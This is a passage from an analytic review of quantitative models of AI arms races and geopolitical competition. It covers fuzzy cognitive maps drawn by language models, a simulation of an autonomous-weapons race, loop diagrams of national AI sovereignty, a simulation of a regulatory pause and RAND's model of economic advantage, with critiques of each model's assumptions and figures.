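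A step in the map has no fixed length, so the four steps to war could take four weeks or forty years. Every arrow takes one step, even though a government can become alarmed in a day and a fleet takes decades to build. The map therefore cannot represent the delays that can destabilise Richardson's arms race model.

The arrow strengths come from one reading of Allison. They take only seven different values, which suggests that they are rough categories rather than separate estimates. Osoba and Kosko expect other analysts to choose different strengths, arrows and factors, and see this as a reason to draw several maps and combine them. They also describe a learning rule that strengthens an arrow when two factors rise or fall together, but they did not use it here. The rule would need a long record of fear, honour and resentment in both countries, and it could strengthen an arrow between two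 factors that only share a common cause. The current map can show what follows from Allison's argument, but an outcome that agrees with the argument is not independent evidence for it.

### Where AI would enter

The following arrows are an illustration and do not come from Osoba and Kosko. They add one factor, AI capability, to the map:

| New arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability → fear | + | Each government worries about what the other could do with AI |
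| Fear → AI capability | + | Frightened governments spend more on AI |
| AI capability → economic dominance | + | AI raises industrial output |
| AI capability → nuclear weapons | − | AI might weaken nuclear deterrence |

The first two arrows close the loop between AI progress and rivalry. A single breakthrough activates fear, which activates AI capability and both military postures. Adding only these two arrows to the simplified map lowers the peaceful share from 14.7% to 12.6%. Adding a restraint instead, such as an agreement on military AI with a direct negative arrow to war, raises the share to 25.7%. Each change adds just one factor, so a headline figure like this depends heavily on which factors the modeller thinks to include.

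As with economic interdependence, the arrow to nuclear weapons would have no effect in these scenarios, because clamping nuclear weapons on prevents AI from weakening them. The modeller would have to represent this danger differently, for example by drawing an arrow from AI capability straight to war.

The map also represents AI crudely, as a single on-off factor. To represent a real or imagined lead, it would need separate factors for each country's actual and perceived capability. Even then, it could not distinguish steady progress from the runaway growth that self-improvement might cause, because no factor can rise above 1.

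### Maps drawn by language models

In *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) divided Allison's 2015 essay on the Thucydides trap into three overlapping parts and had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, draw a map of each. The model listed factors that could increase or decrease, dropped those without a causal link, and gave each link a sign and a strength based on the essay's wording. The three maps had 10, 9 and 6 factors, and the map made by averaging them had 11.

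Panda and colleagues then held the rising power's ambition on to see what would happen if nothing checked it. Seven of eight maps ended with war on. Gemini had drawn only three of the eight, and in one of those war stayed off. Panda and colleagues calculated the other five from these three. Two are averages, and the rest come from multiplying each original matrix by an inverse of the combined one, by analogy with Bayes' theorem, which divides one probability by a total. Bayes' theorem produces a probability, but it is not clear what a causal arrow means after the matrix operation. The evidence from the essay is therefore closer to two out of three than to seven out of eight, and the three parts of the essay overlap and share an author.

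Panda and colleagues also tried cutting the essay into different numbers of pieces. When Gemini processed the whole essay at once, it produced a map with 9 factors and 10 arrows, and the matrix had no nonzero eigenvalues. This is always true of a map without loops, because any influence runs out after a few steps. Nonzero eigenvalues appeared only when the essay was split into seven or more pieces. Panda and colleagues interpret the absence of nonzero eigenvalues as a failure to capture meaningful causes, but a one-way argument can be meaningful too. It is more likely that Gemini extracted a one-way argument from the essay, and that at least some of the loops arose from combining the pieces, as they can when a modeller combines experts' graphs. Unlike Meyer's software, this method allowed loops, but Gemini still produced none from the complete text.

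The same researchers had tested an earlier version of the method on a newspaper essay about ChatGPT by Kissinger and two co-authors. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) report that language models without detailed instructions often confuse positive and negative effects and may invent arrows. With detailed instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 factors in the essay and GPT-4.1 found 20. Gemini's map settled into a four-step cycle in which the use of generative AI rises and falls. Averaging it with GPT-4.1's map changed the prediction to an alternation between human knowledge and human understanding.

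For one paragraph of text, Gemini's map and a map drawn by a person settled into the same two-step cycle, at least for the four factors they shared. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. The instructions also did not remove every mistake. For the same paragraph, Panda and colleagues report a negative arrow from a lack of citations to the difficulty of discerning truth, which should be positive because fewer citations make it harder to tell what is true.

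*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors happen in larger tests of 11 language models. The models were given short descriptions of causes and effects with made-up nouns, so that they could not rely on what they already knew. The best, GPT-4.5, passed 93% of all tests. GPT-4o found every arrow but got the sign wrong in 14 of 24 tests, because it treated statements of the form "the fewer X, the fewer Y" as negative effects. When the models were asked for maps with a certain number of factors or loops, 40 of their 66 failures were due to including too few loops.

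Those models are now old. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that mapped Allison's essay. Gemini converted all 24 descriptions of stated causes into correct diagrams, but it failed all three tests of causal reasoning, which required it to read a short background text and include the mechanisms that experts consider essential. None of the seven language models passed more than one of the three. Three tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and a single missing arrow is enough to fail one. Gemini also passed two out of three when the task was to build a model with equations.

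Allison's essay states some causes and only implies others. If the test results carry over, a language model should get most of the stated arrows right and miss many of the implied ones. It would probably miss the return arrow from fear to military posture, for which Osoba and Kosko cite no passage.

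## A simulation of a race in autonomous weapons

*Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) uses system dynamics to study an arms race in autonomous weapons, such as drones and ground robots that need little human control. System dynamics simulates stocks, flows and the delays between them. It specifies how fast each change happens, unlike a fuzzy cognitive map, whose steps don't represent a fixed length of time.

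The model has two fictitious countries. Nation A, the hegemon, has a larger economy, better technology and stricter ethical standards. Nation B is poorer and starts behind, but its economy grows faster. Wilmes wrote the study as a master's thesis at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) is a shorter version published in a NATO journal.

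### How the model runs

The central stock in each country is its number of autonomous systems, which deliveries increase and retirements reduce. In an arms-race example from the makers of Vensim, the software Wilmes used, retirements equal the stock divided by the average lifetime. By that rule, a country with 1,000 drones that last 20 years on average loses 50 a year.

The computer calculates every flow from the current stocks, uses the flows to update the stocks, and repeats this 256 times per simulated year for 30 years. This is time-slicing with very short periods, so loops cause no difficulty. Each nation continually makes the same decisions:

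1. It estimates how many systems its rival has or is developing. The estimate is three to nine months out of date and may be wrong by up to 25%.
2. It multiplies the estimate by the margin of superiority it wants. The margin depends on how good the rival's systems are and on the balance of personnel and other weapons.
3. It compares the result with its own systems and orders the difference.
4. It waits 0.7 to 2 years for authorisation and 2 to 10 years for procurement.
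5. If the order costs more than the budget allows, it spends a larger share of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence.

New weapons in one country lead to new weapons in the other after an average of roughly 3 to 13 years, depending on the run.

This part of the model derives from one that Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, built in 1984 after a visit to Moscow. Kreutzer's *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races* describes how the public could experiment with it. In one run, both countries start with 100 units of arms and want only parity, but country X overestimates its rival's arms by 10%. X therefore builds up to 110 units to match Y's 100, Y builds up to 110 to match X, X then aims for 121, and the race never stops. In another run, X also wants to be 10% ahead, but Y eventually decides to accept 25% fewer arms than X. Arms then slowly decline, because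 each full round of reactions multiplies them by 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.75, or about 0.91. Richardson's stability condition likewise requires each round of reactions to be smaller than the last.

Wilmes allows larger errors in a nation's estimates of both its own systems and its rival's. A nation that overestimates its rival by 25% and underestimates itself by 25% needs 67% more systems than the rival to believe the two are equal. The model can therefore represent a race that starts by mistake.

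The average quality of a country's weapons changes only as new systems join its stock. Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A has 2,000 systems and country B has 200, all with a quality of 0.2, and that each adds 200 with a quality of 0.6. A's average rises to 0.24 and B's to 0.40. A country with few old weapons can overtake a larger rival in average quality even if both buy the same number of equally good new ones.

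### Which loops the model contains

Wilmes drew the loops as a diagram, based on published research and interviews, and then turned the diagram into equations. The main loop runs from one nation's weapons to the other's fear, spending and weapons, and back. It comes from theories of international relations and Kreutzer's model, and defence modellers at TNO advised on which patterns of feedback to expect.

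Technology strengthens this loop, because a nation wants more systems if its rival's are more autonomous. Wilmes took the main requirements for building good systems, such as skilled researchers, chips and sensors, from a publication by the British Ministry of Defence. In the diagram, rivalry also drives research, which makes each side more threatening. The simulation leaves this out and has AI advance along a preset S-shaped curve in each country, on the grounds that civilian demand drives much of the research. The economy also grows at a preset rate, so military spending does not affect it.

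The model includes only one direction of the influence between AI progress and rivalry. Better AI intensifies the race, but the race affects only how many autonomous weapons the two nations buy, not how fast AI improves.

The simulation represents ethical limits on removing human control as staffing requirements. Nation A needs more operators per system than Nation B and trains them for longer. Most of the staffing figures are estimates from discussions with experts. Operators cost money, and the simulation counts them as military strength, so hiring more of them alarms the rival nation.

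An early version of the diagram included trade, which can calm a rivalry by making two economies depend on each other. Wilmes dropped trade and the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. The simulation also has no diplomacy, so a race has few ways to end unless weapons wear out and are retired or a nation is satisfied with its lead.

The experts included modellers and strategists at TNO, academics at the Netherlands Defence Academy, soldiers from the Dutch army's robotics unit and entrepreneurs who build such systems. Wilmes used one group to design the model and another to check it. He asked them open questions instead of asking for probabilities. All worked in the Netherlands and had ties to defence. Wilmes had hoped to interview politicians and peace organisations too, and acknowledges that the result reflects a Western military view.

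### Thousands of runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, by Pruyt, Auping and colleagues, calls a problem "deeply uncertain" when experts disagree about the model itself, the probabilities and how to value the outcomes. The paper recommends exploratory modelling, in which each run shows what would happen if one set of guesses were correct. The modeller then looks for patterns across thousands of runs instead of trusting a single forecast.

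Wilmes set ranges for more than 60 inputs, including these:

| Input | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial GDP | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Initial autonomous systems | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Initial defence spending, share of GDP | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| Share of military budget for autonomous systems | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
| Time to change the desired margin of superiority | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |
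| Operators per system, before savings from autonomy | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Cost per person | $50,000–250,000 | $10,000–100,000 |

The simulation consisted of 5,000 runs without any policy and 1,000 runs for each policy. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each slice. All values within a range therefore count equally, however unlikely they are. In half of the runs, for example, A spends more than 45% of its military budget on autonomous systems from the start. As with the fuzzy map of war between the United States and China, the share of runs with a given outcome is not its probability.

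To find out which inputs lead to races, Wilmes used an algorithm called PRIM. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, explain that PRIM draws a box around all the runs and trims it, one input at a time, until most of the runs left inside have the outcome of interest. A good box also contains most of the runs with that outcome. About 85% of the runs in Wilmes's best box were races, but the box contained at most a quarter of all races. Wilmes then compared the average inputs of runs with and without a race, a simpler method that can miss combinations of inputs.

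Wilmes also grouped the races by how spending changed over time. Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, had argued that reducing each run to a single number hides changes that may matter for a decision. Wilmes used three clusters for each nation:

| Defence spending over 30 years | Races, by A's spending | Races, by B's spending |
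|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | 93% | 85% |
| Rises sharply towards the end (for B, also swings up and down) | about 5% | 14% |
| Stays constant | about 3% | about 1% |

The thesis lists the smallest shares as 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.01%, but these are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages. If they were percentages, the shares for A would add up to only 93%, and 0.05% of the roughly 2,000 races would be a single race.

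### When races start and who wins them

A run counts as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rises by more than 50% within five years, for example from 2% to just over 3%. In Wilmes and van Waas's results, about 40% of runs lead to arms races, although they write in their abstract that most do. Both nations race in 79% of the runs that lead to arms races.

Implausible runs inflate even the 40% figure. In about 29% of all runs, at least one nation spends more than 46% of its GDP on defence, and all of these count as races. Without them, only about one in six of the remaining runs would have ended in a race. Wilmes kept them because the aim was to find the conditions for a race rather than to predict its cost, but a race that takes up half of GDP may well have different causes from one that takes up a twentieth.

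In a typical race, B starts far behind and invests heavily to catch up. A initially tolerates B's growing numbers because its own systems are better. Once B approaches or overtakes A in quality, A starts buying in large quantities and B responds. Races are rare if both nations react slowly and B cannot build advanced systems. Wilmes and van Waas add that races are also rare if the hegemon has a strong economy. The evidence for that is mixed, because Wilmes found that A's economy grew faster than average in races overall but more slowly in the extreme ones, which make up most races.

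Wilmes suggests that a third party could prevent races by persuading both nations to react more slowly. In Richardson's equations, however, a long delay can destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk describe one possible result as a "chronic arms race", in which countries cycle between build-up, fatigue and renewed fear. The two findings are compatible, since slower reactions leave less time for escalation within 30 years and make a 50% rise within five years less likely, but can still cause the two sides to overshoot later.

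The winner is the nation with the higher product of number of systems and average effectiveness in year 30. A wins 50% of the runs without a race and 24% of the runs with one. Wilmes and van Waas give 26% for the races, which appears to be an unweighted average of three types of race, although one type is far more common. At the midpoints of the ranges, A's economy starts eight times as large as B's and is about three times as large after 30 years. B still often wins because it spends less on people and more on weapons.

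Wilmes concludes that A should stay out of arms races. The comparison does not establish this, because the runs with races also differ in other ways. For instance, B's AI improves faster in them, so A might have lost those runs even without racing. Repeating the same runs with A's reaction switched off would be a fairer test.

### Capping autonomy or hindering the rival

Wilmes tested two kinds of policy. In one, both nations cap autonomy at level 5 out of 10, at which a system carries out its own plan only after a person approves it. In the other, a nation blocks its rival's funding, or the rival's access to researchers and components, whenever the rival catches up. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, shows how often A wins across all runs, with or without a race.

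| Policy | Runs with a race | A wins if there is a race | A wins if there is no race | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| A blocks B's technology | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| A blocks B's funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| A blocks both | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each nation blocks both for the other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
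| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once a nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |

In the more detailed results in the thesis, blocking B's researchers and components barely changes how often A wins. Most of the benefit of hindering B comes from blocking its funding. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that hindering the rival's technological development works under most conditions, but these results do not support that for technology alone.

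That benefit follows largely from how the policy works. As soon as B has as many systems as A, it loses its funding and cannot buy more until its stock falls below A's. This makes it difficult for B to win on numbers or to increase its spending fast enough to count as racing. Blocking B's funding also always succeeds and costs nothing. Wilmes and van Waas suggest spreading stories about "killer robots" until B's own public turns against the programme, but they admit that censorship could prevent this.

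Blocking both funding and technology still fails to prevent a race in some runs. Races remain more likely if A reacts quickly and B develops its systems fast with few personnel. In 46% of the remaining races, only B races, partly because weapons with less autonomy need more operators, and B's spending rises as it recruits and trains them.

The results for the caps are better than Wilmes and van Waas suggest. Every version of the cap reduces the number of races, although they argue that a cap makes races worse by forcing nations to compete on numbers. Wilmes also reports that A wins only 33% of the time with a cap from year 15. This is the simple average of A's win rates in runs with a race (15%) and without one (50%), but only 30% of those runs have a race. With the correct weights, A wins about 40% of the time, the same as with no policy. A cap from the start also leaves A's overall chances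 unchanged and prevents two-fifths of the races. Enforcement is the harder problem because inspectors cannot easily measure how autonomous a drone is.

### The price of human control

If A insists on more human control, it is more likely to lose. This holds even when A blocks both B's funding and B's technology. When the two nations block each other, B wins only a few runs, and in those A needs especially many operators. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that A might have to reconsider its standards, although they warn about the effects on its reputation and on the race. They also propose encouraging B to raise its own standards.

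In the model, however, human control has costs but no benefits. At the midpoints of the ranges, the operators for one system cost A about 14 times as much as they cost B, before any savings from autonomy. A needs about five times as many people, and each costs nearly three times as much, so part of the disadvantage is due to wages rather than ethics. Because more supervision in the model does not prevent attacks on the wrong target, accidental escalation or the loss of a system to a software fault, the simulation cannot show whether the staffing is worth the money.

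### What has happened since 2023

The war in Ukraine supports the idea that one side's drones push the other to respond. It also shows that the model omits a cause of autonomy, jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) names jamming as a driver of autonomy alongside the technology race. Ukraine's stated policy still leaves final decisions to people, and weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. B's advantage from removing people almost entirely is therefore still hypothetical.

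Wartime development cycles of a few months are also well below the 2 to 10 years that the model allows for procurement. If Wilmes is right about reaction times, shorter cycles should make races more likely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the US Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, about as many as A's initial stock. Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether rising spending on such systems is a true arms race or ordinary modernisation. Wilmes's definition cannot distinguish the two, because it counts a 50% rise as a race whatever the reason.

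Real attempts to hinder a rival's technology have been far less reliable than those in the model. Wilmes and van Waas mention Dutch chips in the Iranian drones that Russia used against Ukraine. The US chip controls gave China a reason to make its own chips and rent foreign ones, but B can do neither in the model. Adding those responses would probably weaken the blocking policy further, and would also let rivalry influence the pace of technology.

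## Loop diagrams of national AI power and of a pause

Before writing any equations, Wilmes drew the arms race in autonomous weapons as a causal loop diagram, which uses signed arrows between variables to show feedback loops but does not calculate anything. A plus sign means the two variables change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number.

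*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses such a diagram to study "structural" risks, which come from the way AI and society affect each other. Kilian sorts them by where they begin. Some begin in society, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested system, and others begin with the technology, as when AI makes nuclear weapons easier to find. In a third category, "deleterious feedback loops", the two drive each other. One example is the rivalry over chips, which Kilian traces partly to distrust over China's merging of civilian and military research. (Kilian attributes the US restrictions to the CHIPS Act, but that law mainly subsidises American chip factories.) Kilian admits that it can be hard to tell which side came first, and recommends simulating these loops.

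In 2026, one project produced a detailed diagram of how countries compete for AI power, and another turned a diagram about regulating AI into a working simulation.

### Cabinets, data centres and nations

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Their model has three levels:

- The smallest unit is the cabinet, a housing for servers. A standard one holds 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which together provide 128 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second). Clancy and Naugle chose it because its dimensions should stay the same as chips improve.
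- A data centre houses thousands of cabinets. It also needs cooling water, and about 14% more electricity than its computers use.
- At the national level, the model adds up all the computing power and divides it between training new AI models and running existing ones.

In the diagrams, a nation's AI power is measured by its total computing power and by how many leading AI models it has, both in the newest generation and in earlier ones. The analogy is with air forces, where a few of the latest jets are worth less than a large modern fleet backed by long experience of building aircraft. Sovereignty is the share of this power that comes from domestic sources. Power and sovereignty can move in opposite directions. A country with three units of computing power at home and one rented abroad has 75% sovereignty. If a rival cuts off the rented unit, sovereignty rises to 100% while power falls by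 a quarter.

Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that strategic competition will follow. A conference abstract for the model, *AI sovereignty*, adds that they assume a world of regional hegemons rather than one where AI is a globally shared utility. Rivalry is therefore a premise of the model, although its intensity can change.

### Shortages and investment

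The domestic part of the model consists of "growth and underinvestment" loops, a standard pattern in system dynamics. For example, more chips need more cooling water. As demand approaches supply, the emerging shortage prompts investment, which increases the supply after a delay. More chips can then be installed, until water runs short again. If the investment comes too late, the shortage destroys demand and growth stops. The same structure applies to chips, electricity, skilled staff and training data.

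Because each input has its own delay, a country can have plenty of one and still be held back by another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US output. But an article in Just Security says electricity is already a critical constraint, and relays Elon Musk's warning that by the end of 2026 the United States may produce more chips than it can power. China's tightest limit is chips, judging by Huawei's output.

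### From a rival's gain to a response and back

The competition loop begins when a state starts to judge its own AI power against a rival's. If it feels threatened, it can invest at home, try to weaken the rival, or both. Clancy and Naugle make the model symmetrical, so the rival has the same options. For two countries, A and B, the investment loop has these arrows:

| Arrow | Sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|
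| B's AI power → threat to A | + | None stated |
| Threat to A → A's investment in chips, power, water and staff | + | None stated |
| A's investment → A's capacity | + | Yes, different for each input, length not stated |
| A's capacity → A's AI power | + | None stated |
| A's AI power → threat to B | + | None stated |
| Threat to B → B's investment | + | None stated |
| B's investment → B's capacity | + | Yes, different for each input, length not stated |
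| B's capacity → B's AI power | + | None stated |

The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing, like the reaction terms in Richardson's equations. In reality, the effects shown by arrows with no stated delay also take time.

Attacks on a rival's capacity form a balancing loop. B's gain threatens A, A attacks B's capacity, and B's power falls, which reduces the threat to A. But the threat depends on relative power, so B now feels less safe and has a reason to attack A's capacity, which makes A feel less safe in turn. This longer loop has four minus signs, so it is reinforcing. The diagram does not contain the numbers needed to tell which loop is stronger.

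Clancy and Naugle's structure can represent both effects of the US chip controls, the cut in supply and the spur to domestic production, but Wilmes's simulation includes only the cut in supply.

Clancy and Naugle also identify the inputs as levers. A state can increase its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, or try to reduce a rival's through military strikes, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy. It could also use propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused regional outages and are good evidence that a state can disrupt data centres by military force, but they do not show that Iran was trying to reduce a rival's AI power.

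### The S-shaped curve

Clancy and Naugle expect a country's AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly while domestic resources are plentiful, slowing as they run short, and then levelling off. Foreign chips, workers and models can delay the plateau. Some uses of AI, such as automating routine tasks, would be achievable early. Others, such as having AI run a whole economy autonomously, might need more resources than the country can ever obtain. Sabotage by a rival could make more uses unachievable.

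Nobody has simulated the model, so this curve is a conjecture, and the loops could produce other shapes. Suppose that data centres use all of a country's available 10 gigawatts, that developers want 40% more a year later, and that the government orders the extra supply only then. If construction takes one year, each 40% step takes two years, and use reaches 75 gigawatts after twelve years. If construction takes three years, use reaches only 27 gigawatts in the same period. Growth does not level off in either case, because an S-curve also requires a final limit, such as the most electricity the country could ever supply.

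Technical progress could move that limit, but Clancy and Naugle leave out better chip manufacturing, more efficient training and improved data-centre design. Their main measure, computing power, would also exaggerate China's disadvantage in AI, which is much smaller than its disadvantage in chips.

### A simulation of regulation

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which volunteers spend three months on research projects. Its 2026 announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, describes Will Petillo's plan to model how the world might reach an international treaty pausing AI development, partly to advise activists who want one. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting simulation, in which AI capability, public harm and regulation affect one another.

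The main quantities are AI capability, people's capacity to control AI, present and future harms, public grievance and regulation. All of them run from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions break down. Four sets of influences connect these quantities:

- Capability speeds up its own growth by providing better tools and attracting investment.
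- Capability also helps safety research, but the two compete, because more powerful systems are harder to control.
- Harm and loss of control increase public grievance, which leads to regulation, which slows capability.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while vested interests obstruct it.

Users can adjust some parameters to match their own beliefs and change others by editing the model. The model represents harm as a smooth "incident rate", although public anger often follows a single shocking event.

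Petillo and colleagues' main finding is that regulation comes at the end of a long chain in which each link weakens and delays the response. If there were six links and each passed on 80% of the concern it received, only 26% would remain at the end. They conclude that transparency laws that look weak could matter a great deal if they let governments respond to incidents sooner. Strong public reactions, or politicians who do more than voters demand, could also make up for some of the loss. They do not give a date or a probability for a pause.

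The clearest numerical result comes from a smaller model with two stocks, a growing capacity and a limiter that tries to catch up with it. The simplest equations that behave as Petillo and colleagues describe are:

dC/dt = r(C − L)

dL/dt = c(C − L)

C is capacity, such as AI capability, and L is the limiter, such as regulation. The gap between them, C − L, drives both. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate r − c. If regulation responds more strongly than capability grows (c > r), the gap closes and capability levels off. With r = 0.4 per year, a starting capability of 10 and no regulation at first:

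| c | Capability after 5 years | After 20 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 266 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.4 | 30 | 90 | Grows by 4 a year |
| 0.5 | 26 | 45 | Levels off at 50 |

Petillo and colleagues find that the shape of the curve depends only on the ratio of c to r, and that the other inputs just stretch or shrink it. Their small model leaves out delay, which would also change the shape. If regulators respond to the gap as it was more than about 2.1 years earlier, the gap swings back and forth more and more widely instead of closing, even with c = 0.5. The larger model has delays at every step, so a strong response may not be enough if it comes late.

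### The missing rival

This model largely leaves out international competition. Competition appears as a narrative that can crowd out safety and strengthen the industry's influence over regulators, but the loops Petillo and colleagues describe include no second country with its own AI. That is a serious omission for a model of a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

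Bessent's argument is a balancing loop. Regulation slows American AI, which improves China's relative position. That increases fear in Washington, which weakens support for regulation. If that fear lowered c from 0.5 to 0.3 in the small model, capability would never level off. A treaty that slowed both countries equally would break the loop at its second step, if each could verify the other's compliance. As a more limited alternative to a complete halt, Kilian suggested that developers pause at chosen milestones for extra testing.

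The two projects therefore complement each other. Clancy and Naugle include a rival but have no loop in which public harm leads to regulation. Petillo and colleagues include regulation but leave out the rival, so regulating carries no competitive disadvantage in their model.

### What a diagram needs before it can run

Clancy and Naugle plan to build a simulation and have already collected many of the numbers for it. Their supplement shows how much can go wrong in turning a reasonable arrow in a loop diagram into a usable equation.

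A simulation would first need the right units. Their table of large data centres gives an estimate of 115,290 litres of cooling water for a Google site in Omaha. That is the amount for one hour, so a simulation that took it as a yearly figure would be wrong by a factor of 8,760. They also multiply published estimates of 30–100 kilowatts of electricity per rack by four, because a cabinet holds four servers, but the estimates already seem to cover a whole cabinet. The eleven data centres in their table use about 50 kilowatts for every 32 H100-equivalents, well below the 120–400 kilowatts that the multiplication gives. The diagram's arrow from chips to electricity would look the same with either figure.

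Growth rates are just as important. The supplement gives two for the computing power needed to train a model. One is a factor of 1.35 per year, based on the median of a broad set of notable models, and the other is a factor of 2.4 to 3, based on hardware purchases. After five years, the first gives a 4.5-fold increase and the second an 80- to 240-fold increase. Training time supposedly grows by a factor of 2.57 per year from 1,572 hours in 2025, so a typical training run would last fourteen months by 2027. This trend cannot continue for long, but a diagram would not show that.

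A simulation also needs a length for every delay. Construction times for power stations and data centres are on record, but the time a government takes to become alarmed is much harder to define. For example, nobody can say exactly when China decided to compete with the United States.

Every stock needs an initial value. The ten American sites in the supplement provide about 11.3 zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS), and the one Chinese site provides 0.7. These figures cover only the listed sites, not national totals. Adding the million H100-equivalents that China reportedly rents abroad would raise its figure to 4.7. A modeller would include these rented chips when measuring China's AI power, but not when measuring its sovereignty over computing resources.

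Some of the physical equations already work fairly well. Clancy and Naugle's equations gave training times for known models that ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported durations, with an average of 1.05. There are no comparable data for the political arrows. Petillo and colleagues put everything on a scale from 0 to 1 to avoid the problem of units, but no one can observe whether public grievance is 0.4 or 0.6.

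The conversion is also slow. Reinholtz (2025), in *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, describes it as labour-intensive and uses language models to automate parts of it, such as checking for arrows with the wrong sign. That should save time, but it cannot supply missing measurements.

### Is an unquantified diagram evidence?

Specialists in system dynamics have argued since the early 1980s about whether a modeller can infer a system's behaviour from a diagram. The System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* recounts how Eric Wolstenholme and others proposed that this might be possible. In 1990, Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* popularised recurring patterns called archetypes, which some readers took as permission to move to solutions without simulating anything. Clancy and Naugle's growth-and-underinvestment loop is one of these archetypes.

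Geoff Coyle summarised the stricter, traditional view in a 1999 lecture, *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*. On that view, nobody can infer behaviour from a loop diagram alone, and policy analysis requires a quantified simulation. Coyle then asked whether some problems are so uncertain that numbers add nothing to a diagram. Homer and Oliva answered in *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001) that simulation nearly always adds value. Coyle replied in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva* (2001) that they agreed on a good deal and differed mainly over the value of quantification.

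The argument has continued. *Why we do not always simulate*, a memo published by the System Dynamics Society, argues that projects without data or simulations can be just as rigorous. Clancy and Zaini, one of whom helped create the AI sovereignty model, report significant tensions over whether causal loop diagrams belong to system dynamics at all.

The traditional view seems right on the narrow question of behaviour over time. Richardson's stable and unstable arms races have identical diagrams, with the same arrows and signs, and differ only in the strength of the reactions. *Qualitative Systems Dynamics* (Smith, 2000) shows that a modeller can prove stability without exact numbers, but only in limited situations. Even with good evidence for each arrow, a diagram like Clancy and Naugle's may therefore still be only a hypothesis about whether a race will accelerate or level off.

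Running a simulation does not turn the hypothesis into evidence either. Petillo and colleagues treat building the model as the main benefit, because choosing numbers exposed assumptions they had not noticed. They mostly use the output to check consistency, and reconsider the model's logic when a result looks implausible. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it also biases the model towards what its makers already believed, so a plausible result gives an outsider little evidence that the model is right.

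A stronger test would compare the model with events not used to build it. Clancy and Naugle's future simulation could start in 2022, when the broad US chip controls began, and run to 2026. If its loops are roughly right, it should show Huawei gaining in the Chinese market but still lagging behind Nvidia in total output.

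## RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Clancy and Naugle's diagram shows how AI power, investment and rivalry might reinforce each other, but not whether a country that gets ahead stays ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, uses equations to examine when an early lead in artificial general intelligence fades and when it keeps growing.

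Technological leads have usually faded. A shorter summary of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Sytsma calls a temporary head start a first-mover advantage. A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead widens by itself and the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time. In Richardson's terms, parity between the two is then an unstable equilibrium. The size of a lead doesn't show whether it is decisive, since a country can be far ahead while the gap is closing or barely ahead while it is widening.

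### Four gaps between leader and follower

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap (Δx) is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods make each unit of labour.
- The deployment gap (Δz) is how much more widely the leader uses AI across its economy.
- The hardware gap (Δh) covers chips, data centres and energy.
- The income gap (Δy) is the difference in output per person.

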